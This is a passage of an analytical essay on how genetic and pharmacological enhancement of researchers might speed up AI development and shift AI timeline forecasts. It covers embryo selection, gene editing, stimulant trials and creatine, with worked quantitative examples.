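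A constant hazard rate probably understates the chance of a late arrival for people who expect AI soon. Brendan Halstead's August forecast for the Automated Coder was 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. A constant hazard rate that matched his 60% would leave only a 10% chance of arrival after January 2035, whereas he gave 20%. People who expect AI soon usually allow for the possibility that they have misunderstood the problem, in which case it could take decades.

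Enhancement can matter to someone's forecast even if their median is early. Suppose someone is 70% sure that current methods are on track, with a hazard rate of 30% a year, and otherwise expects a rate of only 2%. Their median is 3.3 years, far too soon for enhanced children to affect it. But they also have an 18% chance of AI taking more than 25 years, and research that ran 1.5 times as fast from year 25 would bring their mean forward by three years. Forecasters therefore need to state how much probability they put after *T*, as well as their median.

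In *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022), Benson-Tilsen develops the argument into a fuller model. It assumes that for the first 20 years after someone invents a method of enhancement, enhanced people have no chance of making AI safe. They then work through ten stages in sequence, each taking two years on average. At a hazard rate of 5%, having the method in five years rather than ten lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points, and having it in ten years rather than 20 lowers it by 3.2. The model also assumes that without this work AI would certainly end in catastrophe, so Benson-Tilsen tells readers who disagree to scale the figures down.

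He also assumes that enhanced people have no effect on when AI arrives, which is the effect a forecaster wants to measure. Suppose that they start work 15 years before they make AI safe, and that some of them work on AI and speed it up by half. At a hazard rate of 5% a year, the benefit of making AI safe in year 40 rather than year 50 falls from 5.2 percentage points to 3.5. The long tail still gives a reason to develop enhancement sooner, but a weaker one if enhanced researchers speed up AI, because AI is then more likely to arrive before it can be made safe.

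### Changing a forecast and changing a decision

Benson-Tilsen's argument is about what to fund, and it can hold even if enhancement doesn't change anyone's median forecast. A funder might still pay for enhancement that could prevent a catastrophe only in the 13% of cases where AI takes more than 40 years, especially if few others fund it. Conversely, a drug might bring the median forward by seven months without giving a government or a company any reason to change its plans.

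The Uncertain Future warned users not to consider a scenario more likely just because a choice matters more in it, though they should give that scenario more weight in the decision. Someone who works on enhancement and wants the work to matter will be tempted to forecast a later date for human-level AI, and someone who wants urgent action on AI will be tempted to ignore the chance that it arrives much later.

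People with early timelines still have practical reasons to plan for later dates. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a response to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It criticises both plans that need more time than that and plans with no fallback if AI takes longer. Genetic enhancement belongs in the fallback, where its value depends on the probability that AI arrives late rather than on the median forecast date.

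### Gains already in the trend

A baseline that extends a past trend already includes past gains in researchers' ability, so *m* should cover only gains beyond those. How much this matters depends on how large the past gains were.

During the twentieth century, average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade in many industrialised countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it, and usually explain it by factors such as better schooling and nutrition. In several countries the rise has since stopped or reversed. If researchers gained as much as everyone else, an enhancement that adds six points over 20 years would only maintain the old rate of improvement, and *m* would be 1. If the Flynn effect has ended, the trend is too optimistic unless enhancement supplies those six points.

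The correction is probably small for AI. Most of the trends forecasters extend cover no more than 15 years, in which IQ scores would have risen four or five points at the old rate. Higher scores also may not have meant better research, since some of the gain seems to reflect familiarity with the kind of reasoning the tests use. Better software, easier access to papers and larger teams have surely done more to raise researchers' output over those years, and the trends also include their effects. The Uncertain Future asked a broad question about all other ways to make researchers more productive, which encouraged users to count these effects twice.

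The AI Futures Project found an error of this kind in its own model in August 2026 and corrected the code. The model had treated the current pace of progress as the pace people would achieve without AI, although AI tools were already speeding up the work. Suppose an ability doubles every four months while AI makes research 1.2 times faster. A model that uses four months as the doubling time without AI, then applies the speed-up again, predicts a doubling every 3.3 months and puts full coding automation too early.

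### Dates that depend on each other

The Uncertain Future treated *T* and *X* as independent, an assumption that can substantially affect how far enhancement brings AI forward. In a simple example, AI is 15 or 45 years away and enhancement is 10 or 30, with each date equally likely, and research runs 1.5 times faster once enhancement arrives. If the dates are independent, enhancement brings AI forward by 4.6 years on average. If the dates are always both early or both late, the average falls to 3.3 years. The average is lower because enhancement can no longer arrive in 10 years when AI is 45 years away, the case that contributes most of the 4.6 years.

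AI itself could create such a link by helping biologists read genomes or find drugs. This would make *T* earlier, but mainly in scenarios where AI is advancing quickly and enhanced people would have little time to contribute before human-level AI arrives.

A deliberate pause in AI development would have the opposite effect, because it would make *X* later and governments or philanthropists might spend more on enhancement in the meantime. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen treats enhancement as one of the main uses of a pause. If enhancement tends to come early when AI comes late, the average gain in the example rises to 5.8 years. A forecast that assumes no slowdown, like the AI Futures Project's, excludes this case.

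In The Uncertain Future, enhanced scientists affected neither the risk of catastrophe nor the pace of enhancement. If they developed better enhancement methods, *m* would grow over time, and the gain in the late tail of the forecast would be larger than with a fixed *m*.

### Ranges replaced by averages

A forecaster who is unsure about *T* or *m* might put a single average into the formula. For *T*, this usually understates the effect. Suppose the hazard rate is again 5%, enhancement makes the pace 1.5 times faster, and it arrives after either 5 or 45 years with equal probability. The average is 25 years, which is later than the 13.5-year median, so using it leaves the median unchanged. Treating the two dates separately moves the median about 20 months earlier, because an early success brings the forecast forward a great deal and a late one does not push it back from the baseline.

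Averaging *m* causes the opposite error, overstating the time saved. Suppose enhancement has an 80% chance of leaving the pace of AI research unchanged and a 20% chance of making it six times faster. The average *m* is 2, which would save half of the time remaining after *T*. But the expected saving is only one sixth, because there is an 80% chance of saving nothing and a 20% chance of saving five sixths. A single *m* of 1.2 would give the right mean date. Large values of *m* raise the average far more than they shorten the wait, since increasing *m* from 6 to 60 can save at most the remaining sixth of the time.

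Many technologies have no average *T* because they may never work. Suppose a drug would make research 1.5 times faster from year 10 but has a 90% chance of failing. If it were certain to succeed, it would bring the median in the worked example forward by 14 months, but the chance of failure reduces this to about two months.

The safest method is to sample *X*, *T* and *m* together many times, preserving any dependence between them, then apply the shifting rule to each sample and read the percentiles from the results. Rayhawk and colleagues required users of The Uncertain Future to enter whole distributions, even when they had a single value in mind, so that the answer would include less likely sequences of events.

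### When the effect is large enough to model

AI forecasts also move a lot for other reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. The November forecast followed a surprise that had less than a 4% chance under the group's most aggressive model three months earlier. Changing the definition can shift a forecast even more. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

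A forecast can be uncertain by ten years and still be seven months too late on average, so uncertainty alone doesn't justify leaving out a known correction. But nobody knows *T* and *m* well enough to be sure of the seven months, and a correction based on guesses for both may add as much error as it removes.

The shifting rule provides a quick test. To bring a date *X* forward by *d* years, the speed-up factor has to be at least

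*m* = (*X* − *T*)/(*X* − *T* − *d*),

and if *X* − *T* is no larger than *d*, no speed-up is enough. A forecaster can choose the percentile that a decision depends on and the smallest change that would alter the decision, then ask whether the required *m* is believable. For a median of 13.5 years and enhancement in year 10, moving the median by one year takes a pace 40% faster. If enhancement comes in year 5, 13% is enough. With a median at the end of 2028, any enhancement that starts in 2028 or later fails the test. On the expert panel's dates, a drug in use from 2036 would need to make AI research only 8% faster to bring the 40% date forward from 2050 to 2049, so anyone who shares that forecast has good reason to estimate *T* and *m* properly.

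## Embryo selection and gene editing

Companies already help IVF patients choose among their embryos by predicted intelligence. The expected gain is a few IQ points, and a child conceived this way in 2027 won't start a research career until the early 2050s. Other genetic methods could produce much larger gains, but nobody has made them work in people, and each year of development delays any effect on research by another year.

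### From variants to a score

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a variant. To find the variants that affect intelligence, geneticists run genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA and test results from hundreds of thousands of people and check, for each variant, whether people with more copies tend to do better on the test. To calculate a person's polygenic score, geneticists multiply the number of copies the person has of each variant by its estimated effect, then add up the results.

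Researchers usually measure a score's accuracy by the share of the trait's variance (the square of its standard deviation) that the score explains. A score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of 0.22 with IQ. This correlation shows up clearly in the average of a large group, but the score is a poor guide to any one person's IQ.

Clinics can test an embryo after about five days of growth. At this stage they can remove up to about ten cells with little or no measurable effect on its development, according to *How to have Polygenically Screened Children*, a guide for prospective parents. A laboratory reads the DNA, a company calculates the scores, and the doctor transfers the highest-scoring embryo first. If that embryo doesn't lead to a birth, the doctor tries the next one.

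### The gain from the best of *n* embryos

The expected gain depends on how much the score varies among the embryos and how far the best one is likely to be above their average. Let *eₙ* be the expected value of the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

Embryos from the same parents differ less than strangers do, because only about half of the genetic variance in a population lies within families. If a score explains a share *v* of the variance in IQ, choosing the best of *n* embryos therefore gains about

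15 × √(*v*/2) × *eₙ* IQ points.

With ten embryos and a score that explains 5% of the variance, the chosen embryo would average about 3.6 IQ points higher than one picked at random (15 × 0.158 × 1.54), before any losses in the clinic.

Results would vary widely between families. Siblings' IQs typically differ from their family's average by 10 or 11 points (one standard deviation), and a score this weak explains little of that variation. About a third of the chosen children would still have IQs below the average for their parents' embryos.

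Each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain than the last. Going from ten embryos to 100 raises *eₙ* only from 1.54 to 2.51, and doubling the gain from ten embryos would take more than 500. The gain would also double if the score explained four times as much variance, which is why companies compete on the accuracy of their scores.

### Why scores predict less well among siblings

The formula assumes that a score works as well between siblings as between strangers, but scores usually do worse between siblings. This is because genome-wide studies pick up other influences along with the direct effects of a person's own genes. Some variants are more common in groups that have better schools or more money. Children also inherit half of each parent's variants and grow up in the home their parents provide, so a variant can be associated with high scores in children because of how it affected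 their parents. And since people tend to marry others of similar education, variants that raise ability become correlated with each other, which makes the effect of each one look larger than it is.

None of this helps anyone choose between two embryos that have the same parents and will grow up in the same home. Researchers therefore test scores on pairs of siblings to see how much better the sibling with the higher score does. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that this test is especially important for companies whose whole product is a comparison of genomes from one family.

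Scores for educational attainment lose a lot of their accuracy in such tests, while scores for cognitive ability lose less. A buyer who sees only the accuracy among strangers can't tell how much of it would remain in them.

### Shulman and Bostrom's estimates

Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) is still the standard reference on the subject. It estimates an average gain of 4.2 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of 100 and 24.3 from the best of 1,000.

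These figures are much higher than the 3.6 points above because Shulman and Bostrom assumed a far better genetic score. They assumed that embryos' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains half of all the variance in IQ. This was an optimistic assumption about future technology. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their paper, calls 7.5 conservative because siblings' IQs have a spread of 7 to 11 points, but that spread includes differences that no genetic score could predict.

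Shulman and Bostrom also considered how the effects would depend on the share of parents using selection. If about 0.25% used it, choosing among two or even ten embryos would have negligible effects on society within a generation. If 10% used it and chose from ten embryos, they expected that a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates would have been selected as embryos. At the same level of use, but with 100 embryos to choose from, selected people would dominate science, law, medicine and engineering. If more than 90% of parents chose from 100 embryos, the IQs typical of eminent scientists would be at least ten times as common in the first generation.

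The bell curve gives similar answers. Suppose that a tenth of children are selected as embryos and gain 11.5 IQ points, while the rest gain nothing. About 1.3% of the selected children would score above 145, compared with 0.13% of the others, so half of the people above 145 would be selected. With a gain of 3.6 points, the share would be about a fifth. If only one child in a hundred were selected and gained 3.6 points, it would be 2%.

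Shulman and Bostrom concluded that embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years. They assumed that predicted IQ would vary among embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, far more than any polygenic score could capture at the time.

### Estimates from real data

Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that selecting from a typical number of embryos, using the polygenic scores available at the time, would produce an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points, or about 2.5 centimetres if parents selected on height.

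They also tested selection on 28 large families with adult children, though only for height. The child with the highest score was the tallest in seven families and shorter than the sibling average in five. This doesn't contradict the estimated gain, which was an average with a wide range around it. But parents who expect the highest-scoring embryo to become their tallest or cleverest possible child will usually be disappointed.

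Scores have improved since then. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) presents the best published result, from a score developed by Herasight, a company that sells embryo selection. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in a short reasoning test in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Previous scores had not exceeded 10%.

Herasight's researchers then compared 4,642 pairs of siblings whom they had left out when building the score. Among unrelated people, a one-standard-deviation difference in the score corresponded to a difference of 0.41 standard deviations on the test. Between siblings, it corresponded to a difference of 0.36, so the score kept about 88% of its effect. A smaller sample of American children aged nine and ten gave a similar result.

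The reasoning test has only 13 questions and takes a few minutes, so luck plays a large part in anyone's result. The researchers corrected for this and, combining both samples, estimated the effect on underlying ability between siblings at 0.45. Substituting 0.45 for √*v* in the formula gives a gain of about 7.3 points from ten embryos, compared with 5.8 using the uncorrected British result. The correction is legitimate in principle, since parents care about a child's ability and not about one short test, but it makes the answer depend on an estimate of how noisy the test was.

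The table compares the three sets of assumptions. The figure for five embryos comes from the same formula, but Shulman and Bostrom did not publish it.

| Embryos to choose from | Score explaining 5% of variance | Herasight's score, corrected, between siblings | Shulman and Bostrom's assumed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 11.9 | 18.8 |
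| 1,000 | 7.7 | 15.4 | 24.3 |

Herasight's column calls for caution because the company would not reveal how it built the score, which it treats as a trade secret. All three reviewers asked for the full method, and one strongly recommended rejection without it. The journal accepted the paper anyway, with an editor's note that nobody can independently verify the headline accuracy. The researchers also ran the same checks on a second score, built from public results, and reported that their general conclusions held.

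*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, independently calculates a lower maximum. It estimates that a score could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ within families, which would limit the gain from choosing among ten embryos to about 6 points. It gives 4.9% for the scores then available. Herasight's effect between siblings is equivalent to nearly 13% before the correction for noise. If the 14% limit were right and applied to similar tests, the company's score would already capture nine tenths of the variance that any score could explain, which is hard to believe given how many people such studies have tested. Either the limit is too low or Herasight's result is somewhat too high, and an outside test of the company's score is needed to settle which.

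The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people whose data was used to build it. Among American children, it kept 66% of its effect in African Americans and about 59% in East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small. At 59%, an East Asian couple with ten embryos would gain about 4.3 points instead of 7.3. This matters for AI because many leading researchers in the field are Chinese.

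### How many embryos a couple really has

Few IVF patients have ten embryos to choose from. A cycle might produce 12 or 15 eggs. Some are immature, some fail to fertilise and many stop growing before day five. A large share of the rest have the wrong number of chromosomes, which is usually fatal to the embryo. The numbers also fall steeply with the mother's age. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives a median of around five embryos.

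Couples may also lose some of the gain after choosing an embryo, because the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. If each transfer has a 50% chance of leading to a birth, regardless of the embryo's score, couples who start with five embryos and end up with a child keep on average only 57% of the gain in the table. Their average gain is then about 1.6 points with a score that explains 5% of the variance, and about 3.1 points with Herasight's score. With ten embryos, they keep 73% of the gain.

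Branwen modelled all of these losses for two groups of real patients, using the best score available in 2016. The estimated gains were 0.39 and 0.68 IQ points, compared with about 3 points if the same score were used to choose among ten embryos with no losses. Couples can gain more by going through several rounds of egg collection before choosing an embryo, if they can afford it and are willing to undergo the procedures.

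No US federal law prevents parents from selecting embryos for intelligence. British clinics may not choose embryos by polygenic score, but some patients have obtained their embryos' genetic data and sent it to American companies. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, reports that professional societies do not consider the technique ready for clinical use. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) adds that there is no agreed standard of accuracy and that little compels the companies to disclose the studies behind their products.

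### Eggs from stem cells

If laboratories could make eggs from stem cells, couples could choose from hundreds of embryos instead of a handful. A technician would turn the mother's skin or blood cells into stem cells, multiply them and convert them into eggs that are genetically her own. Losing some embryos in the clinic would hardly matter, because the second- and third-best would be nearly as good as the best. At 100 embryos, the table gives a gain of about 6 to 12 points with existing scores.

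Biologists can make mouse eggs from stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi, Mitinori Saitou and their colleagues in Japan produced mouse pups from such eggs in 2012, and in 2016 Hayashi's group grew the eggs entirely outside the body. The process is inefficient. When the group made eggs from the cells of male mice in 2023, seven of 630 embryos developed into pups.

Human cells have been harder to turn into eggs. Saitou's group has made the early precursors of human eggs, but nobody has reported growing them into mature eggs that could produce a healthy child. The cells have to halve their number of chromosomes correctly and reset the chemical marks that control which genes are active. Eggs also take many years to mature in the body, which is hard to reproduce in a dish.

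In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon tried another way, putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donated human egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They fertilised the resulting eggs, and about 9% grew to the stage at which clinics normally transfer embryos, but all of them had abnormal chromosomes. Even if this method works one day, it will need a donated egg for every egg it makes, so it could help infertile couples but wouldn't give anyone hundreds of embryos.

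Hayashi estimated in 2025 that the human version of his work was about seven years away. Clinics would then need evidence that the resulting children would be healthy, presumably starting with tests on several generations of monkeys. British law currently permits fertility treatment only with eggs and sperm from people's ovaries and testes. The United States has no statute specific to the technique, but a clinic would almost certainly need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products.

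### Iterated embryo selection

Eggs and sperm made from stem cells would also allow iterated embryo selection, in which laboratories would breed each round of embryos from the best of the previous round. The Uncertain Future included this technique in its questions to users. Shulman and Bostrom thought each round might take six months or less. They estimated that choosing one embryo in ten each round would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten, with diminishing returns.

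I would not take those numbers literally, even as estimates for a mature technology. They use the same optimistic score as the rest of Shulman and Bostrom's table. If ten rounds each gained as much as the first, a score that explains 5% of the variance would give about 36 points and Herasight's about 73. Later rounds would gain less, because selection uses up the variation in the original donors. The score would also become less accurate with each round, because it relies partly on variants that sit next to the ones that affect intelligence, and repeated crossing separates them.

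Nobody knows what a person far outside the existing range of scores would be like. Herasight's researchers found that children with higher scores had slightly fewer psychiatric symptoms on average, which is reassuring about a gain of 5 points. But those were ordinary children, and the result can't simply be extended to anyone so far outside the existing range.

Parents might also object because the children would be less closely related to them. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that this would follow from avoiding inbreeding, which would require a laboratory to use many donors or devote much of its selection to removing harmful variants. Branwen guesses that the first such embryos might cost between $1 million and $100 million to develop, so a laboratory would probably sell the same line to many families. Most couples who go through IVF want a child of their own, and I expect few would accept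 such an embryo.

The main technical obstacle to iterated embryo selection is still making eggs and sperm from stem cells, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. Iterated selection requires making both reliably, many times in a row, whereas ordinary selection among many embryos requires making only eggs, and only once. Nobody seems to have demonstrated the full cycle over several generations, even in mice. Any ban on using stem-cell eggs and sperm in fertility treatment also rules out iterated selection, which no regulator has approved.

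### Editing many variants at once

Gene editing doesn't depend on which gene variants the parents carry, and in principle the gain would grow with the number of edits. Multiplex editing means making many edits in the same cell.

One difficulty with gene editing is knowing which variants to change. Variants close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so a study may link a group of them to intelligence without showing which one is responsible. An edit must change the responsible variant to have an effect, whereas a polygenic score can use another variant that is usually inherited with it.

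The number of edits needed is also a problem, because each one adds so little. If a correct edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 15 points would take 75 correct edits. If geneticists had picked the right variant only half the time, they would need to make 150 edits to get those 75.

Laboratories have made that many changes in animals only in special circumstances. In 2023, the American company eGenesis reported pigs with 69 edits, intended to make their kidneys suitable for transplant into people. But 59 of the edits disabled copies of the same viral sequence, which is much easier than changing 59 different sites. The company also edited cells in a dish rather than embryos, so it could discard the failures and clone pigs from the successfully edited cells.

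The same approach in humans would require reproductive cloning, which many countries prohibit, or eggs and sperm made from edited stem cells. Large-scale editing therefore probably depends on much the same advance as iterated selection. If that advance comes, editing could follow quickly, since technicians could check a cell's whole genome before using it.

People have started at least two pregnancies with edited human embryos. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable a single gene and protect them from HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. His edits didn't match the natural variant he was trying to copy. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. Later laboratory work showed that cutting an embryo's DNA can cause the loss of large parts of a chromosome. Newer editing tools avoid cutting both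 strands of DNA and are safer, but nobody has shown that they can make dozens of different changes in a human embryo without serious errors.

The law is stricter on embryo editing than on embryo selection. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on embryo editing in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and none explicitly permitted it without conditions. The US Congress has repeatedly barred the FDA from considering applications for clinical trials of this use. A few American start-ups have nevertheless raised money for research on embryo editing, which they say is meant to prevent inherited disease. A trial that aimed to raise intelligence would be much harder to get approved, since it would expose a healthy child to the risks of editing.

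### When the children would start work

The early 2050s are close to the earliest that ordinary embryo selection could have an effect, since only a few children already alive came from embryos chosen for intelligence. Other methods would have an effect later, depending on how long they take to reach the clinic.

The table shows how this affects the enhancement date. The years of first use are assumptions, chosen to be fairly optimistic about the science and the law. The last column allows for ten years of births because the children born in a single year would make little difference to a field.

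| Method | Assumed first use | First children reach 25 | Ten years of children have reached 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among a few embryos | 2027 | 2053 | 2062 |
| Selection among 100 or more, using stem-cell eggs | 2037 | 2063 | 2072 |
| Editing of many variants | 2042 | 2068 | 2077 |
| Iterated embryo selection | 2045 | 2071 | 2080 |

Some people would start research before 25. The Uncertain Future counted researchers born through embryo selection from 20 years after conception, and a person with a very large gain might do original work in their teens. This could make the dates in the bottom rows five or even ten years earlier. A gain of 3 points would make less difference, because it wouldn't get anyone through university much faster.

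Large-scale use could, however, be delayed by the need to observe the first children. Nobody can be sure that a method raises intelligence until they are old enough to test, and regulators might want to see them grow up healthy before allowing thousands more. If most parents waited until the first children were ten, large-scale use would begin ten years after the dates in the second column. Progress in AI could speed up the laboratory work, but not the children's development.

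### How many parents would use it

Attitudes can change quickly once a technology works. According to *Genetic Interventions*, Bostrom's slides on public opinion, 18% of Americans said in 1969 that they would use IVF if they were infertile. In 1978, after the first IVF birth, 53% said so.

Selection for intelligence has less support than selection against disease. In 2004, according to the same slides, 68% of Americans approved of embryo selection to avoid a fatal childhood disease and 28% approved of it for strength or intelligence. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, a survey published in 2024, found that 81% approved of screening for cancer and far fewer approved of screening for traits. When Michelle Meyer and colleagues (2023) asked Americans to imagine that they were already having IVF and that screening was free and safe, 38% said they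 would probably use it to improve a child's chances of getting into a top college.

Embryo selection's reach is greatly limited by how few parents already use IVF. Nearly 50 years after the first IVF birth, the procedure accounts for 2% to 3% of American births and a smaller share worldwide. Fertile couples would have to choose an expensive and unpleasant procedure to gain a few IQ points, and Branwen doubts that use in the United States could ever exceed about 10%. Eggs made from stem cells could change this by replacing egg collection, which puts most people off, with a blood sample.

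About 95,000 American babies a year are now born through IVF. If a tenth of their parents selected for intelligence, there would be 9,500 selected children a year. If five in a thousand of those children became researchers, the rate that The Uncertain Future gave its users, there would be fewer than 50 new selected researchers a year. The parents would be richer and better educated than average, so their children might be more likely to go into research. If they were ten times as likely, ten years of births would produce 4,750 researchers by 2062.

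If one in ten of these people worked on AI, they would make up about 0.5% of a field of 100,000. Even if selection doubled their output, which is far more than anyone should expect from 3 IQ points, AI research would go only 0.5% faster. Under the shifting rule, AI that would otherwise have arrived in 2100 would arrive about two months sooner.

A large effect would require a better method and many more parents using it. Suppose that eggs made from stem cells become available in 2037 and that a tenth of all parents use them to choose from 100 embryos with a score as good as Herasight's. People selected this way would then make up about half of those in their generation with an IQ above 145. If by 2072 they made AI research 1.5 times faster, human-level AI that would otherwise arrive in 2100 would arrive in about 2091. The expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute puts a little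 over a third of its probability after 2072, so this speedup would affect the later part of its forecast but not the median.

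## Drugs, brain stimulation and implants for working adults

Drugs, brain stimulation, implants and adult gene editing would all act on people who already do research, so the enhancement date *T* depends only on how long it takes to find a method that works, test it and get it to researchers. If a drug already on the market turned out to help, those steps might take a year or two, which is soon enough to matter even for forecasts of human-level AI in the early 2030s.

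Methods for adults would also reach AI researchers more easily, since an AI company could offer a drug to its whole staff. If half of all AI researchers took a drug that raised their output by 10%, total output would rise by 5%, ten times the effect in the earlier example of embryo selection through ordinary IVF.

The difficulty is finding anything that raises a healthy researcher's output by 10%.

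### Stimulants on simple tests

The best-studied candidates are modafinil, prescribed for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Carl Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance across all the tests by 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil by 0.12. Methylphenidate improved recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) the most. A third stimulant, dextroamphetamine, had no reliable effect. Alexandra Kredlow and colleagues (2019) pooled trials of modafinil alone and found an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations.

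On the IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations is about 3 points and 0.12 is about 2. The conversion probably overstates the benefit, because doing better on a memory test for a few hours is not a gain in general ability.

Reviews disagree about which abilities improve. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* (2018) cites an older meta-analysis by Dimitris Repantis and colleagues, which found that methylphenidate had some effect on memory but no significant effect on attention or executive function (skills such as planning and self-control). *The impact of neuroscience on society* (2015) reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve learning mainly on tests given after a delay. This suggests that the drugs help people store what they have learned, which would be more useful to a student than to someone trying to have a new idea.

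### Stimulants on a hard problem

Few trials have used tasks as difficult as research. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) came closer than most by using the knapsack problem. People see a set of items, each with a weight and a value, and must choose the most valuable combination that stays under a weight limit. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of items that trying them at random doesn't work.

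Forty adults aged 18 to 35 each attended four sessions, at least a week apart. They took a different treatment at each session (30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo), in an order that neither they nor the experimenters knew. In each session they attempted eight puzzles, twice each, with up to four minutes per attempt.

People found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't change this significantly, but they did make people work harder. Good Morning America reported that people took about 50% longer on methylphenidate, and on dextroamphetamine they moved items in or out of the knapsack about seven more times per attempt. Modafinil's effect on effort was smaller and not significant. On all three drugs, each move achieved less, as if the puzzles had become 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4, and people ended with slightly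 less valuable knapsacks. Their first full knapsack also had less in common with the best one, so they seem to have searched less systematically.

For AI research, the differences between people matter more than the average effect. People whose moves were unusually productive on the placebo tended to fall below average on each of the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. Chance alone could bring the best performers back toward the average, but not below it. If this holds for research, stimulants would help least, or do harm, among the people who contribute most.

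That part of the result needs replication, because it is hard to explain why people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine when the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The trial also used single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, and a four-minute puzzle may not require the persistence that a two-year project does. A drug that makes tedious work bearable could increase a researcher's output even if each hour of work gets slightly worse.

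A chess study by Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017) provides some support for this. They gave 39 players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before a series of 15-minute games against a computer. Players on modafinil or methylphenidate thought for longer and lost more games on time, and their overall scores didn't improve significantly. When Franke's team excluded games lost on time, players did better on either drug than on the placebo. Researchers rarely work under such strict time limits, so they might get the benefit without the drawback. But the time limit in the knapsack trial affected only about 1% of attempts, and the extra thinking didn't help there.

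### Drugs that researchers already take

Kokotajlo's remark that study drugs had not substantially accelerated any field is informative because many people have taken them, including a fifth of the scientists in the poll that The Uncertain Future used. The British Psychological Society's *Smart drugs aren't so smart after all* (2023) says that most university students consider it normal to take them.

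Suppose a fifth of researchers regularly take a stimulant. This is probably an overestimate, since many people in the poll may have tried one only a few times. If the drug doubled their output, their field would move 20% faster, and other researchers would find it hard to compete without it. If it raised their output by 5%, the field would move 1% faster and nobody would notice. The lack of a visible acceleration therefore rules out a large effect but not a small one.

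Past trends already include any effect of existing use, so only additional use would change a forecast. In the 5% example, going from a fifth of researchers to all of them would make research about 4% faster. If this happened in 2028, human-level AI would arrive ten months sooner if it were otherwise due in 2050, and two weeks sooner if it were due in 2029. The 5% is a guess, and Bowman and colleagues' result suggests that the true figure for very able people could be zero or negative.

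A new drug might do better, but there is a general reason to expect large gains to be difficult, which Benson-Tilsen discusses as Algernon's law in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024). If a simple change to the brain made people cleverer without reducing their survival or fertility, evolution would probably have made it already. The law has exceptions, because people today have plenty of food and may accept drawbacks that would have mattered to their ancestors. For example, a drug that made the brain use more energy might be worthwhile for someone who can easily eat more.

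New drugs also have a timing problem, because it usually takes more than ten years to get from a promising compound to an approved drug. Regulators approve drugs to treat diseases, so an enhancement drug would probably reach the market as a treatment for something like dementia, then spread to healthy people. That spread could be quick. Biologists discovered the hormone GLP-1 in the 1980s, and the first drug to imitate it reached the market in 2005. By 2024, after newer versions had proved very effective for weight loss, about one American adult in eight had taken a drug of this type. If a cognitive drug followed the same course, most of the wait would come before anyone knew it worked.

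### Creatine and electrical stimulation

Creatine, a cheap supplement, helps cells store energy, so it might be an exception to Algernon's law. *SRG 4*, a 2014 guide for a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that Gwern Branwen would not have been surprised if it gave ordinary people 3 extra IQ points. An early trial in 45 vegetarians had found a large benefit.

Julia Sandkühler and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger trial, in which 123 adults took 5 grams of creatine a day for six weeks and a placebo for another six. The best estimates were equivalent to gains of about 1 IQ point on a reasoning test and 2.5 on a working memory test, but neither was statistically significant. Vegetarians benefited no more than meat-eaters. Creatine could still be worth taking, since it is cheap and safe for most people. But a gain of 1 or 2 points would be very hard to detect in a researcher's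 work, and people can already buy creatine.

Evidence that electrical brain stimulation improves cognition is mixed. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through part of the brain. Jared Horvath and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy adults and found no reliable effect on cognition. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2023) found modest average improvements from alternating current across about a hundred studies, some of them in older people or psychiatric patients.

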